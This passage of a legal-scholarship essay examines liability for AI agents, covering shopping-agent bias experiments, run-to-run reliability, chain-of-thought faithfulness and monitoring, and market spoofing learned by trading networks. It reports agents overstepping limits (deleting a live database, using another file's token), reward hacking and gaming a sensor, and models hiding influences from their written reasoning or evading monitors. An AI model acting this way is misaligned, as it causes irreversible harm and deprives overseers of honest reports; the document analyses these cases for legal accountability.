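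A known bias can still be hard to remove. When Besbes and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, the effect of position hardly changed. When they also told the agents to put price first, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position bias remained. An instruction to the model is therefore a much weaker protection than a spending cap that other software enforces.

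Sellers can use the same methods. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. This made no significant difference in three-quarters of the product and model combinations, but a large one in the rest. A new title for one mousepad raised its share of purchases by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 and about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4, but had no clear effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes how to put a value on such wording by raising the product's price until the agent is equally likely to choose a rival. A seller who has done this knows how much extra the agent will pay for a phrase, and probably knows more about the agent than its user does.

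### Results that do not carry over

A test is useful to a deployer only if the agent behaves the same way in real use. Microsoft's experiments suggest that this is a lot to assume. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. They ran each experiment five times and measured how much each purchase was worth to the customer:

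U = V × F − P

Here P is the price, V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, and F is 1 if the purchase meets the whole request and 0 otherwise. If a customer asks for dinner at a restaurant with parking and the agent buys dinner at one without it, the customer loses the full price of the meal.

When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A deployer who tested an agent only on a short list would have had little warning of this drop.

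The order in which offers arrived had an even stronger effect. Every model favoured the first offer, choosing it between 60% of the time (GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, which chose the third offer 13.3% of the time) and 100%. If the offers are equally good, taking the first does the customer no harm, but an agent that favours the first offer will also miss a better one that arrives a moment later.

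Position in the search results, by contrast, made little difference to the leading models. GPT-4.1 chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the list. In the mock shop, position affected the same model's choices so much that a seller who moved from the second row to the first could have charged 91% more without losing sales. The shop showed eight products instead of three, and its agents could not question the sellers before choosing. Besbes and colleagues found position effects in plain text lists too, so page layout is not the whole explanation. Whatever the reason, a deployer who tested GPT-4.1 in only one of these settings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

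Experience with human shoppers is also an unreliable guide to what a shopping agent will do. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 sessions by five models with data on people. The agents searched more thoroughly than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce the chance that they would inspect a listing. But the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern the human shoppers did not show. A court deciding what a reasonable person would have expected of a shopping agent should be careful about assuming that it behaves like a human shopper.

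*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another test by the same two researchers, in which eight models shopped in a simulated store. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they had a vague instruction and had to pay an artificial cost to look at product details. The deployer can at least make the instruction more specific.

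Test results also go out of date. While Besbes and colleagues were writing their study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The preview version had tended not to choose products in the top row, but the final version favored them. One fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25.1 percentage points, although the products had not changed. When the researchers repeated their August 2025 tests in late September, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias toward the top row had grown, even though the model's name was the same.

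A newer model can do better than an older one on one test and worse on another. When eight products were identical except that one cost 1% less, Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to choose the cheaper one 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5%. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 higher than the others, the older model failed to choose it 6.7% of the time and the newer one 28.7%. Besbes and colleagues have since extended the study to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and they report in a poster on the revised study that a product's position still affects different models differently.

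If a developer changes the model inside an agent without telling the deployer, the deployer has tested a product it no longer has. It seems unfair to blame the deployer for not repeating the tests, unless the developer warned in the contract that the model might change. But a deployer can't reasonably expect a shopping agent to be free of errors. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that agents failed nearly half the time when Visa tested them on tasks such as buying a television.

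### How often an agent repeats its result

If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on each task, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing 20 tasks in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of completing all 20, it would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time on each.

The assumption that the tasks are independent matters a great deal. An agent that always fails at refunds, which make up 5% of its work, and always succeeds at everything else has the same 95% success rate as an agent that fails at random on 5% of every kind of task. The first agent's deployer can discover the problem with a single refund test and give the refunds to somebody else. The second agent is harder to manage, because it will usually pass any test that the deployer runs only once.

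Real agents seem to be a mixture of the two. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran agents repeatedly on each of 50 tasks under identical conditions. The share of tasks on which the result varied ranged from 18% for an OpenAI model to 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet.

On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet succeeded in 19.3% of individual runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, Sonnet would have succeeded in all five runs on about 0.03% of the tasks. It actually did so on 12 tasks, or 13.8%. It succeeded in only some runs on another 12, and never on the remaining 63. So a lot of the uncertainty was about which tasks the agent could do, and a deployer can reduce that uncertainty by testing. But Sonnet was unreliable on half of the 24 tasks it completed at least once, and a single successful run on a task could not have shown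 whether it would succeed consistently.

In a dispute, a deployer who watched one successful demonstration has weak evidence that the agent was fit for the job. If the deployer ran the same task five times and saw the agent fail twice, they knew that failures were likely, even if nobody could explain them.

In a less technical study of product recommendations, 600 volunteers put 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times in total and almost never got the same list twice, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. A list counts as different if even one brand on it changes, so buyers who get different lists can still make the same purchase.

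An agent can also get the same result in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether an agent succeeds consistently, takes similar steps each time, and uses similar amounts of time and money. A deployer who checked only results would not notice if an agent usually fixed a login problem by asking for help but occasionally did so by using a token from another file.

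*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers chance, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's plans as possible causes of inconsistent results. The distinction would be useful to a court because the deployer wrote the instructions and could have made them clearer, while the developer has much more influence over how the agent plans.

### The case for models that people can read

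A developer can sometimes build a model that needs no separate explanation, instead of testing a black box or prompting it for an explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). At the time, researchers were developing many methods for explaining a complicated model's output after it was produced, often by fitting a simpler model that produced similar outputs.

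Rudin argued that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. If the simple model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person relying on it may not know which cases.

Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its formula was secret and may have used more than a hundred facts about each person. Rudin described a simpler model that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

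Her argument was strongest for data in a table of meaningful facts, so it applies quite well to the shop owner's trained network, which used ten such facts. A short list of rules or a simple formula might have worked equally well. If so, the owner could ask why the developer sold her a system that neither of them could understand. A court might find that question more useful than asking why the network ordered 340 units.

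The argument is much less useful for language models. Nobody has a short list of rules for reading a web page, comparing two products and writing to the seller. A company that wants an agent for such work has to use a black box and decide how much to believe its descriptions of itself.

### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Many recent language models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the text faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

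In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions once normally and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that a professor favoured that answer, or hidden data that appeared to contain the solution. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

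Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is honest. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where the models could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of their reasoning.

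Later work was more encouraging about using this text to monitor models. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. When they made the hints harder, so that the model had to work through several steps to use them, its written reasoning showed what it was doing. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

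That reassurance depends on harmful actions being difficult enough to require written steps, but deleting a disk or accepting the first offer takes little reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve even hard problems without visible reasoning.

The shopping experiments contain a smaller example of the same problem. Besbes and colleagues looked at the reasons agents gave when they failed to choose the best product. Some agents had apparently not noticed any difference between the products. Others identified the best one but chose another without justifying the choice. A third group gave reasons for rejecting the best product, such as that its lower price was a "display error" or a "pricing error".

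Suppose the customer's agent in the pump example wrote "pricing error" in its log and then accepted the $40 quote. A court would probably treat the note as a sign that the price looked wrong, but it should still compare the quote with the market price, because agents in the mock shop used the same words about a product that really was cheaper. The absence of such a note would be even weaker evidence that the agent had not noticed the low price, since the models in Chen's experiments usually didn't mention the hint that had influenced them.

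### What a lawyer might use an explanation for

An explanation that is too unreliable for one legal purpose may be good enough for another. These purposes include predicting what an agent will do before deploying it, stopping an action in progress, and proving afterwards what happened.

An agent's explanations are close to useless for predicting what it will do. An agent that picks products from the top row will probably explain its choice by the price or the reviews, and a deployer who believed that would predict its choices badly. Repeated tests that change one detail at a time are much better, with the limits already described. A readable model of the kind Rudin recommends is better still where one exists, because the model itself is the explanation.

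Written reasoning can be more useful for stopping an action, because it doesn't have to be complete. If a coding agent writes that it will look for another token, a monitor that reads this can block the next step. This helps even if the agent doesn't always write down its plan, as long as the monitor is an extra protection and the deployer doesn't treat silence as proof of safety. The monitor has to be automatic, since Railway's servers deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. A fixed rule against deleting live data would be more reliable than a person or a monitor, but somebody has to think of it in advance.

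After an incident, proof depends mainly on records of what the agent did, such as the request that PocketOS's agent sent to Railway. A good record would also contain the instructions, everything the agent had read and the exact version of the model. An investigator could then rerun the situation many times. If the agent deleted the disk in 40 runs out of 100, the developer would struggle to call the deletion a freak event. If it did so once in 10,000 runs, the deployer would have a good argument that ordinary testing could not have revealed the danger. Neither result would explain why the agent deleted the disk, but a court may not need that explanation to decide what was foreseeable.

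### Desai and Riedl's proposals

The 2026 journal version of *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* proposes changes to how developers train agents and to what agents tell their users. Desai and Riedl think that people who fear rogue shopping agents often ignore protections that online commerce already has. In one of their examples, an agent tries to buy a rare book whose price two pricing programs have driven up to $24 million. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds the user's credit limit, and the agent reports that the purchase failed.

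They are right that a credit limit would stop an agent from buying the $24 million book. But it does not stop an agent from paying 20% too much for everything, and it might not have stopped the shop's order for $19,720. The experiments suggest that small, regular losses like these are a more realistic worry than absurd purchases.

Desai and Riedl also rely on value alignment, training a model to act in line with human values. Developers often describe the aim as making a model helpful, honest and harmless. The article recommends adding loyalty to the user, an idea from agency law. Suppose a user asks for a phonograph for less than $450, and the agent buys one for $350 when another seller has the same one for $300. The agent's developer may have a deal with the more expensive seller. The user sees a purchase well under her limit, so she sees no reason to complain.

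Loyalty to the user is a sensible goal, but current training doesn't guarantee it. Desai and Riedl point out that the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 put instructions from the platform and the developer ahead of those from the user. A company could therefore give its agent secret instructions to favour certain sellers.

However, the agents in the mock shop made poor choices without any conflict of interest. To the user, an agent that overpays because of a secret commission looks the same as one that overpays because the product was in the top row. Training for loyalty might reduce the first problem but not the second.

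A tester could tell them apart by switching the commission between two sellers at random and keeping everything else the same. If the agent's purchases followed the commission, it would be disloyal, whatever reasons it gave. Such a test could also help implement Desai and Riedl's idea of a safe harbour, a law that would protect companies whose agents had passed rigorous tests. They imagine "mathematically provable" tests, which seems optimistic for a language model, but a statistical test of loyalty is feasible. The protection would have to lapse when the developer changed the model, because of results like the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

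They also recommend that agents disclose to the other side that they are AI agents, although agency law does not require this. A supplier who receives this notice can refuse to deal with the agent or ask a person to confirm a strange order. But the notice would also make it harder for the supplier to claim that it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

In Desai and Riedl's other proposals, the agent would tell the user after an action why it had acted. If it spent $150 on sending a document overnight, for example, it might explain that the user had called the delivery urgent and set no price limit. They think this could help determine whether the agent had stayed within its authority. But they warn in a footnote that such explanations may not match how the system works, and they doubt that an explanation should imply liability. Chen's results support that caution. In the $150 example, a court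 would hardly need the explanation, since it could read the user's message and see that it contained no limit.

Desai and Riedl's most useful suggestion is that an agent should explain itself before it does something irreversible. If the shop owner had seen a notice that the network was about to buy 340 units at $58, she could have stopped the order without understanding the network. She could have done so even if the notice gave the wrong reason for the purchase, as long as the quantity and price were correct. The ordering software should therefore take those details directly from the order rather than from the model's description of it.

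It is hard to decide when the agent must ask for permission. OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action, but the journalist who received the $31.43 eggs said it had not consulted him. The agent at PocketOS wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test system. If the model decides which actions are serious, it can misjudge an action and therefore fail to ask. A fixed rule, such as requiring permission for any payment over $5,000 or any deletion of stored data, avoids this. Desai and Riedl recognise that asking about everything would frustrate users, and a user who approves fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

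## Market manipulation and negligence: legal tests that ask what someone intended or could foresee

Repeated tests can show how often an agent does something, but some laws also require proof of intent. Under US rules on market manipulation, the same series of orders can be ordinary trading or a crime, depending on the intent behind it. Programs now place many of those orders. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, reports that by early 2010 automated systems accounted for over half the trading in several major products at CME Group, which runs futures exchanges in Chicago.

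Negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm through carelessness, depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, not on intent. This test is also awkward to apply to a program whose behavior nobody can predict.

### Spoofing

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as oil, at a set price on a later date. Traders can see the orders waiting on the exchange, and a large order to buy suggests that the price may rise. A spoofer exploits this by placing a large order and cancelling it before anyone can accept it. A 2010 US statute banned spoofing, which it defines as placing an order that one intends to cancel before the trade goes through.

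The definition of spoofing depends on intent because honest traders cancel orders all the time. A firm that has offered to buy oil at $70 will withdraw the offer if bad news arrives. The only difference is that a spoofer plans to cancel from the start.

On 3 November 2015, Michael Coscia, the owner of Panther Energy Trading, became the first person convicted of spoofing in the US, according to the National Law Review. His trading program was a clear box, and prosecutors could show what it was for because its programmer testified. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, quotes the testimony that Coscia had wanted the program to act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The program cancelled its large orders after a fraction of a second, when somebody filled part of them, or once its small orders on the other side of the market had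 gone through.

Suppose a firm trains a neural network to trade oil futures and rewards it only for profit. The network has 10 contracts to sell. It offers them slightly above the current price, then places an order to buy 500 contracts slightly below that price. Other programs treat the large order as a sign of demand and raise their bids. One of them buys the 10 contracts, and the network cancels its buy order.

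Assume that this earns an extra $300 if the cancellation comes in time and loses $5,000 if somebody fills the large order first. If q is the chance of that happening, the average profit from each attempt is

300(1 − q) − 5,000q = 300 − 5,300q

The result is positive as long as q is below about 5.7%, so training will reinforce the pattern. It will also favour quick cancellation, which makes q smaller. The network could find the pattern while trading live or, Bathaee suggests, copy it from old records in which prices rose after traders placed and withdrew orders. Either way, nobody at the firm has to want a decoy or know that there is one.

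WatersTechnology's *Spoofing* reports one market specialist's view that an algorithm could start spoofing after enough small adjustments, without its developers or traders intending it. The algorithm doesn't have to be a neural network for this to happen.

An investigator with a copy of the network could run it thousands of times in a simulated market. If the network nearly always cancelled the order for 500 contracts just after selling the 10, that order would be hard to explain as a real attempt to buy. But the simulations would show only how the order affected the network's profits, and a prosecutor would still have to find a person who intended it.

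### Scopino's solution and later enforcement

Scopino worked for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, but wrote the article in a personal capacity. He compared the states of mind that the main rules require:

- **Price manipulation:** a specific intent to create an artificial price.
- **Wash trading** (taking both sides of a prearranged trade): intent.
- **Spoofing:** more than recklessness, so at least intent.
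- **Manipulation by fraud:** recklessness is enough.

Recklessness means disregarding a serious risk, which is worse than ordinary carelessness. A firm that merely tested its network badly would therefore break none of these rules. Scopino gave the example of "banging the close", trading heavily in the last moments of the day to move the closing price. He thought this might be lawful if Dagger, a Citigroup trading system that the bank described as self-learning, did it without anyone wanting it to.

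Exchanges can set stricter rules than the regulator does. Law360 reports that CME's guidance treats recklessness as enough to violate its spoofing rule, whereas the CFTC said in 2013 that reckless trading was not spoofing. Even CME's standard doesn't cover a firm that was only careless.

Scopino's solution was to use an existing rule, CFTC Regulation 166.3, which requires firms registered with the regulator to supervise their business diligently. The CFTC can bring a case under it without proving that anyone broke another rule. Under past decisions, liability also seemed to depend only on whether a reasonable firm in the same business would have supervised better. He suggested adding an explicit duty to have employees monitor trading programs for improper behaviour.

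This approach is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to find intent in a network. The firm's offence is that its people failed to watch for spoofing. But the regulation applies only to firms that have to register, mainly those that handle other people's trades or advise on them, so a firm that trades only its own money may not be covered.

The CFTC has since used the regulation in spoofing cases. Rostin Behnam, then a commissioner, said the agency could charge firms with poor supervision even if prosecutors couldn't prove intent, according to *CFTC puts new spin on spoofing cases*. He cited a January 2017 settlement with Citigroup, but that case involved spoofing by human traders, not by Dagger.

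The CFTC also brought more manipulation cases, going from roughly six a year between 2009 and 2017 to 26 the following year, according to its enforcement director (Markets Media, *CFTC Ramps Up Anti-Spoofing*, 2018).

Intent has remained hard to prove even against people. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025) describes the case against Logista Advisors and its chief executive. In 2017 the firm accepted an order over supervisory failures that let an employee spoof repeatedly. In 2023 the CFTC accused the chief executive of spoofing in hundreds of trades and the firm of still failing to supervise properly. It alleged that the suspect orders made up, on average, more than 80% of the contracts on offer at their price.

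The defendants argued that their orders looked just like other traders' genuine ones, and that the CFTC was relying mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures. In December 2025 the CFTC agreed to permanently drop the case, including the supervision claim. No court ruled on the defendants' argument, but a firm whose network had learned to spoof could argue the same thing, and there would be no trader to cross-examine.

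Spoofing remains an enforcement priority, although the CFTC's enforcement director has declared the "era of regulation by enforcement" over (Clifford Chance, 2026). In May 2026 a trader, Sidney Lebental, agreed to pay $200,000 and stop trading for a month, without admitting or denying the spoofing allegations (Bloomberg Law, *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing*, 2026). He had allegedly spoofed on about 50 occasions in 2019 (Orrick, *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market*, 2026). All of these cases concerned what people had allegedly done or asked for, so none tested what happens when a program learns to spoof by itself.

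### Bathaee's strong and weak black boxes

Bathaee, a lawyer with a degree in computer science, thinks the trouble with trading programs will spread to most areas of law. He distinguishes two degrees of opacity. An expert can probe a weak black box and roughly rank the facts that affect its output, which allows imprecise prediction. Nobody can do even that with a strong black box, before or after the event.

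He admits that these are idealised categories, and the strong one may be nearly empty. Anyone with a working copy of a network can change its inputs and observe the effect. Researchers did this with some of the most complicated models available when they measured how product tags affected shopping agents. A system becomes a strong black box mostly because somebody deleted the relevant version, failed to record its inputs or refused to let an expert test it. A court can respond to those failures without solving a computer science problem.

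Bathaee's main example is a network that trades shares and has access to a Twitter account. Its designer gives it only one goal, to make a profit. The network learns to place and withdraw orders, and to repost news articles before and after it trades. The price of a share then collapses within seconds, the network profits, and investors sue for manipulation and for false statements in the reposts. The designer says truthfully that he never planned either tactic and can't tell what part they played in the strategy.

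Opacity defeats several kinds of legal test here, according to Bathaee:

- **Intended effect:** The investors have to show that somebody meant to distort the price, but the network's conduct doesn't reveal what its designer wanted.
- **Reasons:** Some laws examine the basis for a decision. If a bank's network values houses and an investor suspects that it ignored their size, the investor may be unable to prove it.
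- **Intent as an entry requirement:** Someone who accuses a US government body of unconstitutional discrimination normally has to show a discriminatory purpose. A claim about a biased program may fail before any expert gets to examine it.
- **Foreseeable harm:** In negligence, the defendant is normally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen.
- **A link between the wrong and the loss:** A fraud victim usually has to show reliance on the lie.

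The reliance requirement can hurt the company that uses the black box. Suppose an investment fund's network buys shares in a company that lied about its research. The fund has to prove that the lie influenced the purchase, but the network may have given the research no weight. Bathaee says the fund would need a copy of the network as it was when it bought the shares, so that an expert could change the false information and see whether the network still bought them. Funds therefore have their own reason to keep old versions of their networks.

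### The sliding scale

Bathaee rejects a general rule that AI systems must be transparent, because it might ban the most capable ones and would favour big companies that can afford to comply. He also rejects applying strict liability to all AI, because he thinks such liability makes sense only if developers can predict the harm and then prevent it or insure against it.

That objection is overstated. The firm with the oil-trading network could require every large order to stay on the exchange for at least a second. If this raised q from 2% to 8%, a decoy would go from gaining $194 on average to losing $124, and training would stop favouring decoys. The firm could impose this rule without understanding the network, and strict liability would give it a reason to do so.

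Bathaee proposes instead that the legal test should vary with how closely people supervise a system and how well they can understand it.

| | People can understand the program | The program is a black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Ordinary tests of intent and causation | Using the program without understanding it counts as evidence about intent and foreseeability |
| **Less supervision** | Looser tests, based on whether the user was negligent | Broad liability, with the user or creator bearing the risk of the opacity |

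At the lenient end of the scale, the oil-trading firm uses a written rule, and a trader watches it and can stop it. The rule orders 500 contracts whenever there are 10 to sell, and cancels after a tenth of a second or as soon as anybody fills part of the order. Ordinary law works well here, because someone who wanted 500 contracts would have little reason to use this rule. If the rule instead cancelled only when the price moved by three cents, the order might be genuine, and a court would need to know why the firm chose that rule, much as the Singapore courts had to ask why B2C2's programmer chose a price of 10 bitcoin.

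At the other end, the firm leaves the trained network to trade all night with nobody watching. It has probably not broken the present spoofing law. Under Bathaee's proposal, a court would ask whether it was reasonable to let the network trade alone at all, instead of requiring specific intent. He says the answer "may simply be no". The firm would then be liable for spoofing it did not want or predict.

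If a trader watches the same network for a month and sees it cancel nearly every large order just after a small sale, existing law may be enough to hold the trader liable. Bathaee points out that such a trader might be wilfully blind, which courts treat much like knowledge. Wilful blindness requires that the trader believed there was a high probability of spoofing and deliberately avoided finding out. The case for a new rule is therefore strongest when nobody was monitoring the network's trades.

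The weak point of the scale is what counts as supervision. A firm that has someone watch the trading on a screen gets a more lenient test, but that person may be unable to follow it. Scopino cites reports that the fastest firms could complete a trade in under 10 microseconds, while a blink takes about 350,000 microseconds. A court would have to ask whether the supervisor could have noticed the trading pattern and stopped it, perhaps with automatic alerts.

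Bathaee concedes that his proposal would require revising many laws. Judges can't just remove the word "intent" from a statute. Requiring intent also makes sense for the most serious penalties. Criminal securities fraud can carry up to 25 years in prison, which is far too harsh for carelessly training a network. A negligence test is much easier to justify for fines and compensation.

### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

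The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue against testing for intent in these cases. They say present AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a law that depends on intention might give immunity to anyone who uses a program instead of a person. In their view, the people and companies who design and use the program are always responsible.

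They suggest two ways to hold those people responsible. The law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could use an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Where a rule requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would instead require reasonable care from whoever designs, maintains or deploys the AI. If the law already demands more, as it does of people who manage others' money, that higher standard would still apply.

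The presumption of intent covers only foreseeable consequences, so it doesn't help much with unpredictable behaviour. A firm could still say that it hadn't foreseen the spoofing. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. A court could use factors like these to decide whether the orders for 500 contracts were decoys, but it would have to decide separately whether the firm was to blame.

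The objective standard is more useful. A court applying it to the oil-trading firm could ask whether the firm had rewarded the network for profit alone, whether it had checked how often the large orders went through, and whether it had any alarm for repeated cancellations. The court could answer these questions from the firm's records. Scholz would treat a contracting program as its user's agent, but Ayres and Balkin use agency more as an analogy. A court could apply their standard without deciding the network's legal status.

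Ayres and Balkin justify this by arguing that tests of a person's actual state of mind exist mainly to protect human freedom. For example, US law makes public figures who sue for defamation prove actual malice (a knowing or reckless falsehood), because fear of lawsuits would otherwise discourage people from saying true and useful things. Ayres and Balkin say a program has no freedom to protect and can't be discouraged in this way.

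Liability can discourage a company from using a trading program, since the company might have to pay for the program's mistakes. Honest trading firms place and cancel many orders, which makes it easier for everyone else to buy and sell. If these firms could be accused of spoofing whenever the pattern of their programs' orders looked suspicious, some would place fewer orders. This is a reason to define reasonable care clearly in advance, perhaps as a list of required tests and limits, rather than leave it to a jury after a price has crashed.

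Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI. For spoofing, their proposal creates a higher duty. A firm whose human trader carelessly cancelled orders in a suspicious pattern would not be guilty of spoofing, whereas a firm whose network did the same could be liable. The difference is defensible because a regulator can question the trader and read his messages but can't do the same with the network. A firm that uses something nobody can question should have to show that it took care. Some legislators have gone further and proposed statutes that remove the intent requirement.

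### Whether an unforeseeable act can be negligent

According to Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), companies that develop AI often say they can't know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. It may seem that they therefore can't be negligent, because nobody can take care to prevent something unforeseeable. Bathaee makes a version of this argument, writing that if even the creator of an AI can't foresee its effects, a reasonable person can't either.

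The argument confuses foreseeing the program's decision with foreseeing the harm. A driver with worn brakes can't say which car he will hit, or on which road, but he can foresee a collision. Courts commonly ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and Bathaee himself quotes the legal scholar Dan Dobbs, who wrote that a defendant must have been able to foresee "the kind of harm that was actually suffered". In a well-known Scottish case from 1963, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was badly burned in the explosion. The House of Lords held that burns from the lamp were foreseeable, and that it didn't matter that nobody could have expected an explosion.

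Suppose a company stores other people's frozen food and trains an agent to run the cooling. The agent earns a reward for keeping the electricity bill low, as long as a thermometer on one wall reads below −18°C. It learns to run only the fan beside the thermometer when electricity is expensive. The reading stays low, the rest of the room warms up, and $200,000 of fish spoils.

The company could truthfully say that it never imagined the trick with the fan. But spoiled food is the most obvious thing that can go wrong in a cold store, and a second thermometer connected to an alarm would have caught the problem whatever its cause. US courts sometimes assess such precautions with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

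B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If the thermometer and alarm cost $400 a year and would prevent a 1% yearly chance of losing $200,000, the company should have bought them, because they would avoid an expected loss of $2,000 a year. It could estimate P from tests or from failures at similar warehouses, without knowing how the agent would cause the failure.

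The same reasoning applies to the oil-trading network. Scopino and Bathaee have described programs that learn to manipulate markets, so a trading firm can now hardly claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable, even if it couldn't have predicted the order for 500 contracts.

Asking about the kind of harm is less helpful when nobody had considered that kind of damage. Suppose the cooling agent learns to switch its compressors on and off in rapid bursts, and the vibration cracks a wall in the building next door. The neighbour loses if the relevant kind of harm is spoiled food, but she may win if it is property damage. As with the PocketOS deletion, the result depends on how broadly the court describes what happened.

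This problem grows with the range of things an agent can do. A cooling agent can cause only a limited range of damage, but an agent with access to a company's email, bank account and files could cause almost any kind. If foreseeing "some kind of harm" is specific enough, its deployer is liable for nearly everything. Bathaee's proposal has the same problem, because he would replace foreseeability with "conceivability" for unsupervised black boxes, and almost anything is conceivable. That would bring negligence close to the strict liability he rejects.

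A foreseeable harm can also happen despite reasonable care. If the warehouse had two thermometers, an alarm and a sensible testing programme, and the agent still ruined the fish, the company was probably not negligent and the owner of the fish bears the loss, unless their contract says otherwise. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents. Answering that question means choosing who should pay for accidents nobody could reasonably have prevented, and better evidence about the agent won't settle that choice.

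Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence as the law's most general and flexible way to deal with harm from AI models with many uses, at least while there is little advance regulation. This flexibility is useful for automated agents because courts can expect more care as companies learn what their agents do.

### Whether human and machine contributions can be separated

More recently, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that courts will often be unable to work out what the user did and what the agent did. They describe modern agents as having "fluid agency", meaning that their behaviour depends partly on chance, changes as the user interacts with them, and adapts to new situations. For example, a user asks an agent for a report on climate policy, and the agent shifts the focus on its own from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting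 to a warmer climate. The finished report mixes the user's choices with the agent's, and nobody can reliably separate the two.

Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the law should treat human and machine contributions as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibility, but only as a practical default when reasonable record-keeping has failed to show where something came from. For civil wrongs, they would replace the search for a cause with strict liability for businesses or with no-fault compensation schemes designed for particular industries.

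The argument is fairly convincing for authorship, where the law may need to know who wrote which part, but less so for harm, because liability doesn't usually require separating the human's contribution from the machine's. A program can't owe damages, so a court only has to distinguish between the people involved. It can ask who chose the goal, tested the agent, gave it access or ignored a warning, even if nobody can say whose idea a particular step was. Courts have also long dealt with harm from several inseparable causes, such as two carelessly lit fires that merge and burn down a house.

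Suppose a trader complains to a language-model agent that his sales are going slowly. The agent suggests placing some large buy orders, he asks whether they might be filled, and it offers to cancel them quickly. If he approved the plan knowing that the orders were meant to be cancelled, he had the intent that the spoofing law requires, even if neither he nor an investigator can say who came up with it. The conversation log would be better evidence than prosecutors usually have.

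Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, gives another reason to doubt that the mixture is always inseparable. Yao distinguishes agents that drift from their task on their own, agents that people use purely as tools, and agents that plan with a user. Ordinary product-liability rules would still govern pure tool use. The trader's afternoon is an example of joint planning, while the network that spoofed overnight was closer to drifting. Mukherjee and Chang's description fits the trader much better than the network, because nobody was interacting with the network at the time.

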